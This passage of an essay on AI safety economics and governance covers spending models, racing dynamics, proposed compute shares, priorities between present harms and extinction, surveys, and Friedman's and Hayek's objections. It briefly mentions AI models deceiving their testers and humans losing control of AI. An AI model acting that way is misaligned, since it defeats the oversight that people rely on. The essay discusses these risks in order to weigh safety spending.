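f × T × w > 1,

where f is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and w is what people would pay to be rid of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the main case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and people should spend nothing. A strong case for safety spending therefore needs both a serious risk and some way for money to reduce it. Jones has no data on how effective the money would be, so his simulations draw it from nearly the whole range between useless and almost perfect.

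These results leave out future generations. If the typical person also cares about one further generation as large as the present population, the best amount to spend on safety rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Whether to care about that generation is a value judgment that no measurement of AI could settle.

In slides for a November 2025 talk, Jones (2025) summarised his results on a related question: how large a chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. If each doubling of income adds equally to a person's welfare, the answer is 33%. If extra income loses its value faster, the answer falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well mostly want more years of life. But if AI also halved death rates, even these cautious people should accept about 25%. As in Gan's model, the answer depends heavily on how fast extra goods lose their value.

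In Jones's model, the same typical person pays for safety and benefits from it, so nobody gains at another's expense. In reality, the cost could fall on taxpayers, AI companies or their customers. Jones notes that AI developers' decisions have huge effects on outsiders, and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to fund safety research. A chip tax would put much of the cost on developers, who would pass some of it on to customers.

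### What rivals do

A developer that gives up capability research may lose its lead to a competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more into speed and the risk rises.

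In their model, building AGI is worth the risk to the firms only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. An invented example shows why. Suppose that AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, and that building it carries a 40% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm $300 billion, whether or not it took part. A single firm with no rivals would expect to lose $60 billion by building AGI, so it would stop. Now suppose that five equal firms are racing and that the risk would stay at 40% if one dropped out. A firm that drops out expects to lose $120 billion. A firm that stays in expects to lose $108 billion, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning the prize if there is no catastrophe. All five therefore stay in, although each would be better off if nobody raced.

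This critical number also determines whether extra chips make the industry safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the risk of doom when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work along with its capability research, but they raise the risk when there are many. A government that restricted chips to make AI safer could therefore make it less safe in a market with only a few developers.

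The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, adds that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower, safer course, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. That gives some support to Amodei's hope of setting an example, provided rivals believe the commitment. In the model, mergers can also be beneficial, but they would leave customers with fewer suppliers and might shut out new firms. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows, however, that rivalry can also make firms hold back, as each waits to learn from the others' experiments.

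How much a company gives up by slowing down first depends heavily on how soon its rivals would notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which eventually reaches a point where it wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes much beyond that point. If each is slow enough to find out, both may continue until disaster strikes. Paying for outside auditors may therefore reduce every other sacrifice, because a firm gives up less by slowing down when its rivals quickly follow.

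### Proposed minimum shares

Some proposals give a figure without modelling it. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which Gan cites as an early example. The AI Futures Project suggests that, once AI fully automates programming, developers should have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

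The table applies both proposals to the developer in Gan's model, on the assumption that budgets translate directly into compute.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, before any rule | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| One third of research, taken from capability research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| One third of research, taken from customers | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% |

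The one-third rule does not specify which uses of compute should shrink. A developer could meet it by cutting capability research by about a quarter, or by leaving that research alone and taking almost half of its customers' compute. Either would be a large change for Anthropic, whose safety share was about 6% of research compute. "A third" is easy to remember and to campaign for, but nothing in the models of Gan or Jones favors it over other fractions, and its supporters could disagree sharply about which of the two middle rows they meant.

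The AI Futures Project is much clearer about who gives something up. Under its proposal, capability research would lose nine tenths of its compute, while today's customers would get more than before. People waiting for better models would lose out, as would shareholders who had hoped to profit from them. The main purpose is to slow AI down, and the group notes that the 70% minimum for customers could do that without any rule on safety. The Institute for Progress proposes that, past a threshold of danger, resources should move out of automated AI research into either wider use of existing AI or work that makes further automation safer. Both proposals assume that customers can use the extra compute. At Anthropic, paying and free users accounted for at most about a third of compute spending in early 2026, so a 70% minimum would mean at least doubling their share, and chips would sit idle if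 customers did not want that much.

To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their most advanced methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked.

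The group wrote these proposals in about a week and calls them tentative. It regards fixed shares as second best because they slow AI most at the start of the takeoff period, when it thinks extra time is least valuable. It would prefer that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. With three companies, that adds up to about a 40% chance over 17 months. The group puts preventing extinction first and calls this level "enormously high", but accepts it in the example because it doubts that the United States could go much lower by itself without falling behind China.

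### What a shared goal settles

People who agree that they want to avoid a catastrophe can settle some questions without agreeing on anything else. Within Gan's model, they should all prefer to do more of the safety work early, since that lowers the risk without taking more from customers. They should also all want to find out how much safety research speeds up capability research. Gan tested how large an error a regulator could make by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. If freed chips can serve customers, the largest avoidable error is 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Knowing whether safety research also advances capability would cut that error to zero, but knowing whether it is unproductive would not reduce it.

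People who share the goal can still disagree about how much to give up. Suppose a regulator triples the service budget, so that customers lose about six months' worth of services instead of two. With the best timing Gan found, and freed chips serving customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 51% to 34% for someone who starts from a 75% risk. For someone who starts from a 5% risk, the same model gives a fall from 2.6% to 1.5%. The four extra months of lost services reduce the risk by 17 percentage points in the first person's estimate and by about one in the second's. The second person could reasonably refuse the increase without caring any less about human survival, and might prefer to direct the effort at harms that the model leaves out.

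Even if they agreed on the risk, they would still have to decide whose services to cut. Gan's model leaves this open because it treats all customers as one and does not track who pays.

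## Which harms and whose priorities does safety include?

Gan and Jones both treat safety spending as protection against a single kind of catastrophe, but many people would spend the money on something else. Ten engineers with a year to make AI safer could look for signs that a model is deceiving its testers, find out why a hiring tool rejects qualified women, stop a chatbot from encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts, or make a hospital's software fail less often. All of this can count as safety work, so two people who both want a developer to give safety 20% of its compute may want it used for quite different things.

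### Catastrophe first or present harms first

Some people want funding to go first to preventing a catastrophe, especially one in which humans lose control of AI. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, goes further, telling Mills in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) that he doesn't believe anyone can scale AI safely.

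The argument for this order is that people can recover from most harms and learn from them, but not from extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, defends the general rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. With 8 billion people alive, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths. The best reply is that nobody knows whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion, and that under this rule a large enough loss would justify almost any spending on almost any imagined danger. The spending also has to reduce the risk, as in Jones's model.

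Others would start with the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, worse working conditions and damage to users' mental health. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender took this view in a 2023 essay in *Scientific American*. So did Chen (2023), who directs policy at the research institute Data & Society, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects on behalf of the global South that wealthy people in the North promote the fear of extinction, while countries such as Kenya have already lived through misinformation wars.

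Present harms already have victims, most of whom had no say in the technology, and the remedies are often known. A company can test a hiring tool for bias this month and learn by next month whether its fix worked, but it can't observe whether it has lowered the chance of extinction. People who put catastrophe first can answer that certainty doesn't make a harm large. They can add that victims of discrimination can already sue in many countries, while nobody could sue after a permanent loss of control.

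*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make later disasters more likely or harder to handle. For instance, a government would struggle to contain an epidemic if its citizens no longer believed official warnings. This argument only partly reconciles the two sides, because it gives someone who fears extinction a reason to work on misinformation, but perhaps not on a biased hiring tool.

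Experts don't separate present harms neatly from future ones either. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Five stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed practical safeguards: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. People who prioritize present harms have worried about the last two for years.

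These figures depend on the definition of a catastrophe, which included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the threshold for deaths. An expert thinking of money and one thinking of deaths could therefore give the same rating to harms of very different sizes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

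### Safety as ordinary engineering

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) proposes treating AI safety as the newest branch of the discipline that made aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines safer. Engineers in those fields build in backups, monitor continuously, and revise the rules as evidence accumulates. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from before November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested concrete fixes. She wants compulsory tests for AI in critical settings and a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. She argues that people who disagree about extinction could support these measures, because they can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits.

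David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026, applies the same approach to loss of control. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he wants developers to rely on safety experts from fields like nuclear engineering, because AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than those fields do.

The obvious objection is that aviation learned from crashes. Kasirzadeh replies that safety engineering has always developed step by step and that AI standards could do the same. This approach works when people can still investigate after a failure, and the attack on Hugging Face suggests that some warnings come early enough to study. It doesn't help if the first complete failure leaves nobody able to learn from it.

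Systems safety also has little to offer people who lose out because a product works. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main fear is for jobs, including his own. A self-driving truck that never crashed would meet the aims of systems safety and still put him out of work.

### The case for speed

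For people who put progress first, the main danger is delay. Amodei concedes much of their argument when he writes about his father's death. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay means about 500,000 more deaths.

Counting only lives, a month's delay is still worthwhile if the extra safety work lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.006 percentage points, since 0.006% of 8 billion people is about 500,000. Someone who puts the total risk at 5% will easily believe that a month could achieve this, but someone who puts it at 0.005% will think it impossible, because the required reduction is larger than the total risk.

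President Trump argues for speed because of competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, WINS," he wrote in September 2026, promising to keep the United States ahead. The best reply is that winning does a country little good if it can't control the AI it has built. This reply is weaker if China would build the same system anyway with worse safeguards, so both sides need to estimate how close China is and whether it would slow down too.

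Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, raised several objections to a slowdown that month. In an interview described in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, he said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and that predictions of extinction were "not grounded in science". The 0% estimate is hard to defend, because weak evidence for a disaster doesn't prove it impossible. His complaint about the evidence is stronger, because the predictions rest on argument and on incidents that fell far short of an AI takeover.

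Huang also questioned motives. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he thought the companies calling for a slowdown wanted relief from existing laws. He is right that a slowdown might need relief from one law, since Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, but the waiver would not excuse developers from paying for the damage they do. The same argument applies to Huang, because Nvidia, worth $5.3 trillion at the time, sells chips that a slowdown would probably make less urgent to buy. He answered that Nvidia's success depends on safe products, but Amodei could say the same about Anthropic.

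Huang's alternative was to treat safety as an engineering problem and apply existing liability laws. This makes sense for harms a company can pay for, but not for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

"We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should," Huang said. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) points out that Huang had recently told companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina sees a reversal, but the statements are compatible if Huang wants each company to judge its own situation. On that reading, he and Amodei agree that danger can justify slowing down. They disagree about whether AI is that dangerous yet and whether companies should slow down together.

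### Do the harms compete for attention?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. The talk must cause something, such as more investment in AI, and that must then draw attention away from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, but it grants that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could well be a distraction.

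Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines about existential risks, others saw five about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. All then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

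Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result that the larger third experiment did not reproduce. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

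This is good evidence about how readers react to headlines within a few minutes, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Even if readers can worry about bias and extinction at once, engineers have limited time to divide between them. The evidence on institutions is thinner and mixed. Kasirzadeh's review suggests that extinction had not crowded other safety topics out of the journals by 2023, while OpenAI's writing mentioned ethics far less than safety.

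*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that people should generally assume different concerns about AI don't compete, though sometimes they do. That seems right about arguments, since someone who distrusts AI companies over one harm may listen more closely to warnings about another. It also holds for some research. A tool for reading a model's internal reasoning might reveal both prejudice and deception. But when a company has to choose between a team to protect teenagers' mental health and one to prevent the development of biological weapons, the two harms compete for its money regardless of how the public feels.

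### Is survival an exception?

People disagree about how likely extinction is, so preventing catastrophe is part of this dispute even though, as those who put it first can point out, nearly everyone shares an interest in survival. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to an outcome such as extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasters who put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Hubinger's figure was more than 10% within a decade. Support varied even for the 2023 statement, which mentions no number or cost. In one poll, 70% of American voters agreed with it, while in another only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

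A shared interest in survival doesn't give everyone the same reason to wait, either. An American aged 80 has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and one aged 20 has about a 0.1% chance. Suppose that AI would halve both figures, and that delaying it by a year would cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The delay would lower both people's risk of dying by that one point, but it would also deny them AI's benefits for a year, which would raise the older person's risk by 2.5 points and the younger person's by 0.05. If they consider only their own survival, the older person should oppose the delay and the younger person should support it. The older person may care more about her grandchildren than about herself, but she could reasonably hold a different moral view.

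Someone also has to provide the money. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study judged users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governments most responsible for addressing them. That is a reason to charge developers, but it doesn't determine how much they should pay.

### What the public says it wants

In most surveys about AI safety and speed, far more people favour safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a 2025 Gallup survey about government rules, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a similar question about companies from that year's Axios Harris poll. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the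 AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC.

| Survey | Who answered | What they chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
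| Axios Harris, 2025 | US public | Companies getting AI right even if progress is slower, or moving fast and risking mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 14,239 adults in seven countries | Pairs of proposed regulations, aimed at either safety or innovation | Safety ahead by 12 points |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
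| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64%, 8% and 27% |

The size of the lead depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It also found that 57% preferred banning a local data centre to having one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% preferred a ban to a centre with safeguards.

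Lundgren and Tallberg's method makes it harder to favour safety automatically, because people had to weigh it against other features of each proposal, such as whether governments or companies would be in charge and whether the rules would be national or international. A 12-point gap means people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. If the features varied independently, half of the pairs would have had the same aim on both sides, and people would have chosen safety in about 62% of the rest, a clear majority but much smaller than Gallup's. The preference was modest in India and not statistically significant in China. It was also weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional jobs, a group that includes most of the people who set priorities at AI companies.

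These results don't show which harms people want safety work to reduce. Gallup didn't ask which rules people wanted to keep, so someone worried about identity theft and someone worried about extinction could both be among the 80%. AP-NORC's questions about the government's priorities are more useful. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said so about innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans gave more weight than Democrats to growth and competition, and less to the environment.

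Other surveys also suggest that many people worry most about work. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of 3,488 American adults surveyed in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers wanted to build public pressure for regulation, so they measured what moves people to act. Someone may rank extinction as the worst outcome and still not join a campaign about it.

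Individuals also hold conflicting goals. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most of the people who accepted slower development must also have wanted the country to lead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults that September, similarly found that Americans wanted AI to slow down but also wanted the country to develop it faster than China and hoped for medical breakthroughs. When people rate each goal separately, they don't have to say which they would give up first.

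### Reasonable disagreement and denied conflict

The American philosopher John Rawls explained in *Political Liberalism* (1993) why thoughtful people who argue in good faith still disagree. The evidence is often conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations matter still weigh them differently. Important terms are vague, and everyone judges partly from their own experience. Rawls called these and similar difficulties the burdens of judgment. They apply readily to AI. "Catastrophe" can mean a financial loss equivalent to 10,000 deaths or it can mean a million deaths, and a truck driver and an alignment researcher have good reason to notice different dangers.

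Rawls concluded that when citizens use political power to settle fundamental questions, they owe one another reasons that others could reasonably accept. He was writing mainly about the state and about people with different religions and philosophies. If his standard applies to AI developers at all, a developer defending a delay would have to explain why it thinks the risk is high enough to justify what patients and customers lose. Saying that everyone wants to survive wouldn't be enough, because opponents of the delay already agree with that.

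The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thought Rawls left too little room for conflict. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), she argued that every consensus excludes somebody, and that deciding which views are reasonable is itself a political act. She wanted democracies to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight each other's ideas but accept each other's right to defend them. She warned that when leaders present a contested decision as the only sensible one, the losers have no respectable way to oppose it, and the conflict returns as moral condemnation or support for extremists.

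Amazon's response to Amodei's proposal illustrates what worried her. Financial Express' *'Scaring people is unnecessary'* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." The spokesperson added that companies should release models only after rigorous testing. But rigorous testing takes time, and somebody has to decide when to stop. People who see no choice to make between progress and safety have no reason to ask what patients lose during testing or what risks bystanders still face afterward.

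Chen makes a related argument from American history, drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. He says the Truman administration defined Black Americans' right to safety as freedom from "lawless violence". Reformers then worked to modernise police procedure, which made it harder to challenge violence that followed the rules. Chen fears that "AI safety" will have the same effect. For example, warehouse workers who object to constant surveillance might get an audit showing that the cameras are accurate, while the surveillance continues.

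Some of the moral condemnation Mouffe predicted is already visible. Huang accuses his opponents of ulterior motives, and Kokotajlo says that researchers who help to scale AI "are doing something wrong". Kokotajlo's judgment would follow if he were right about the risk. But a researcher who honestly puts the risk at one in a million disagrees with him about its size, and calling her work wrong will not change her estimate.

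There is still a good case for seeking consensus. Mouffe's adversaries need to be able to contest a decision again, as when a party that loses one election wins the next and repeals the law it opposed, but extinction can't be reversed. This seems to be the best argument for treating survival as special, because people have to survive to keep disagreeing about everything else. It justifies putting irreversible harms ahead of reversible ones of similar size and likelihood, though not any particular safety share. It also applies to a permanent dictatorship built with AI, which a developer could make more likely by concentrating power in the name of safety.

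Developers that want to slow down together also need some agreement, because each would give up more by slowing down alone. Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principles for different reasons, and even Mouffe thought that adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality. People may be able to agree on particular safeguards in a similar way. In the Gallup survey, 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters, including 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A worried parent and someone who fears extinction can both support independent testing, but they would still have to agree on whether to test first for harm to suicidal teenagers or for risks from biological weapons.

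## Who gave AI companies the right to decide for the public?

A worried parent and someone who fears extinction may disagree about which AI risks to test for first. They could settle this by voting, but company executives currently decide for them. In 1970, Milton Friedman objected to executives making this kind of decision about inflation and pollution.

### Friedman's argument about taxes

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), Friedman argues that an executive works for the company's owners, who usually want him to make as much money as possible while respecting the law and ethical custom. He adds that a "social responsibility" means something only if it sometimes requires the executive to act against the owners' interests. His examples include an executive who holds down prices to fight inflation, or who cuts pollution by more than the law or the company's interests require.

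When an executive spends company money on a social cause, the money comes from shareholders if profits fall, from customers if prices rise, and from employees if wages fall. Any of these people could have given to the cause themselves, so the executive makes a difference only by spending their money differently than they would have. Friedman concludes that he is "in effect imposing taxes" and deciding how to spend the proceeds.

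Friedman objects mainly on principle. Democracies use elections, legislatures and courts to make taxes follow the public's wishes as far as possible, but the executive decides alone whom to tax, how much and for what. Shareholders may choose him because he is their agent. But once he collects and spends taxes he is really a civil servant, and Friedman thinks voters should choose civil servants through a political process. Friedman also doubts that the executive would spend the money well. Running a company doesn't make someone an expert on inflation, and even an expert would have to decide how much of the burden his own customers and shareholders should carry.

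Friedman anticipated the reply that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He answered that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not win democratically. His answer is a problem for AI developers, who rely heavily on the argument from urgency. Amodei, for example, wanted companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because laws take time.

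Considered as a tax, safety spending has been fairly small so far. Anthropic spent an estimated $360 million on safety compute in the first half of 2026, about 2.2% of its revenue from paying customers. If it passed the whole cost on to those customers, the effect was like a 2% sales tax; if not, shareholders paid. A six-month delay to a major model would cost both groups far more, and they would have no more say in that decision than they have in the current spending.

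### Is preventing your own harm a tax?

Friedman's argument applies better to charity than to safety. When Anthropic helps the World Health Organization write its Ebola reports, it benefits people it had not endangered, whereas testing a model for dangerous behaviour mostly limits harm that the company itself might cause.

The difference matters because Friedman assumes that the money already belonged to the shareholders. Suppose a factory saves $1 million by letting its waste run into a neighbour's well. Part of that money is in effect the neighbour's, and a filter on the waste pipe would stop the factory from taking it. Bystanders likewise bear the risk when a developer releases a model without enough testing, and nobody has asked or paid them. They have at least as much reason as the shareholders to complain of taxation without representation.

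Friedman's own principles support the bystanders. He defends markets on the grounds that everyone cooperates voluntarily and benefits, "or they need not participate". Someone who catches an engineered virus never agreed to participate. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Friedman accepted that effects on third parties can justify government action, so he would presumably want a legislature to decide how much risk developers may create. But where the law requires little, treating every further precaution as a tax would leave a company free to impose almost any risk on strangers. Ethical custom, which Friedman also expects executives to respect, is a better guide, since most people think it wrong to endanger strangers for money.

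His answer about urgency is also weaker than it looks. The 2025 Gallup survey suggests that supporters of AI safety rules have persuaded most of the public, but not Congress. However, Gallup did not specify how much people would have to give up for such rules, and a person could favour them and still oppose a particular six-month delay.

Investors' consent is another difference. Friedman allows that owners may want something other than money, as the founders of a hospital or a school do, and that the manager's duty is then to provide it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warned investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurt near-term shareholder value. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that it also warned them its structure could lead to decisions that conflict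 with their "short, medium or long-term financial interests". An investor who bought shares after reading these warnings has little ground to complain that Anthropic is taxing her. A saver whose pension fund bought the shares for her has a slightly better case. Shareholders in Google's parent company and Meta have a better case still, because those companies' charters contain no such purpose.

Customers did not agree to this, but they can usually go elsewhere. Friedman counted on them to leave companies that spent too freely on social ends, and he tolerated a sole proprietor who did so partly because proprietors rarely have monopoly power. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and if they slowed down together, as Amodei proposes, customers would have nowhere else to go. Friedman's argument is therefore much stronger against a coordinated slowdown than against one cautious company.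 Government approval of the slowdown would partly answer his objection.

The tax argument also gets stronger the less a developer's spending has to do with preventing harm from its own models. Anthropic spends partly to set an example for rivals and to keep democracies ahead, and reasonable investors or customers might not want to pay for either. Even a developer that reduces only its own risks must decide how much risk to accept. An executive who accepts a 0.4% chance of a serious accident, because lowering it to 0.1% would cost too much, has set a safety standard for people who did not choose him. This is closer to regulating than to taxing, but it raises Friedman's question of who should appoint the regulator.

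### Hayek on managers who serve the public

The economist Friedrich Hayek worried more about power. In *The Corporation in a Democratic Society* (1960), he argued that corporations gain "undesirable and socially dangerous powers" when people allow or press them to use their resources for ends other than long-run returns on shareholders' capital. Like Jensen after him, he thought a broad duty left managers too much discretion. He expected that society would not leave that discretion in private hands for long, and that governments would end up controlling the companies.

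Critics of Anthropic have made a similar complaint. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published "MisAnthropic", a statement urging people to reject what it called an attempt to accumulate power in the name of the greater good, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* The signatories included Oliver Hart, who wants companies to pursue what their shareholders care about, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Mint notes that advocates of both slower and faster AI development backed the campaign.

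Hayek's remedy would do little about the power that troubles these critics. A developer that cared only about profit would still own a model that could help a terrorist, and its managers would still decide how carefully to test it. Shareholders' interests would limit the managers' aims without making the model less dangerous. Hayek is more persuasive about the powers that developers claim because of their missions. A company that sold software for profit would have no special reason to decide which countries should lead in AI.

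### When companies act like governments

The management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Hayek's. In articles from 2007 and 2011, they observed that multinational companies already did some of the work of governments, especially where states were weak. Companies ran health programmes, set standards for workers' rights in their suppliers' factories, and wrote rules for whole industries. Friedman had told executives to leave politics to the state on the assumption that a state was there to make the rules. Scherer and Palazzo thought globalisation had made this assumption unrealistic.

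Under their theory, known as political CSR, companies in this position need to justify themselves in public. The theory draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom a political decision is legitimate if it comes out of open discussion in which the better argument can win. A company should therefore explain its decisions to the people they affect, listen to objections, and change course when the objections are good.

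Scherer and Palazzo's best-known example is the Forest Stewardship Council, which has certified responsibly produced timber since the 1990s. Its members vote in separate chambers for economic, social and environmental interests. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries, so timber companies cannot pass a rule by themselves. An AI developer with a finished model could in principle ask a similar body to vote on a six-month delay, with chambers for the industry, for people waiting to use the model, and for people who would bear its risks without using it.

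AI models are harder to govern in this way than forests. Environmental groups can visit a forest, and it will still be there after a year of debate, but few outsiders can test an unreleased model, and a rival may release something similar before the chambers agree. Someone would also have to decide who represents the billions of people outside the industry.

The philosophers Waheed Hussain and Jeffrey Moriarty objected that political CSR lets companies help make the rules, when they should answer to the people who make them. This seems right about AI. Developers have knowledge that any rule-maker needs, but they can provide it as witnesses without having a vote.

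Giving shareholders more votes would not help bystanders either. *Fallacies of Corporate Analysis* (2020) quotes the legal scholar Abram Chayes, who wrote in 1966 that shareholder democracy is misconceived because shareholders are not "the governed of the corporation". Shareholders who dislike a company's decisions can sell their shares, but bystanders endangered by its models have no similar way out.

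Amodei concedes most of this. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one," and gave this as one reason he favours regulation. His discomfort is to his credit, but it does not give anyone else a say. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to provide some of the missing authority through unusual ownership structures, and both have asked members of the public for their views.

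| Body | Who appoints it | Who can remove or overrule it | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sitting trustees elect new ones | Founders and employees acting together | Some major decisions in advance; more through the directors it elects |
| Anthropic's founders, voting together | Nobody; the charter gives them the power | Nobody, while enough of them stay | Almost everything, since they help to run the company |
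| Anthropic's public shareholders | Anyone can buy shares | The founders, in general votes | Published accounts and warnings about risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own directors | State attorneys general, through the courts | Most of what the company's board sees |
| People in public input exercises | The company or a partner recruits them | The company, by not taking their advice | Sample answers and proposed rules |

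### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is meant to have five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. The trust owns a special class of stock that earns nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it.

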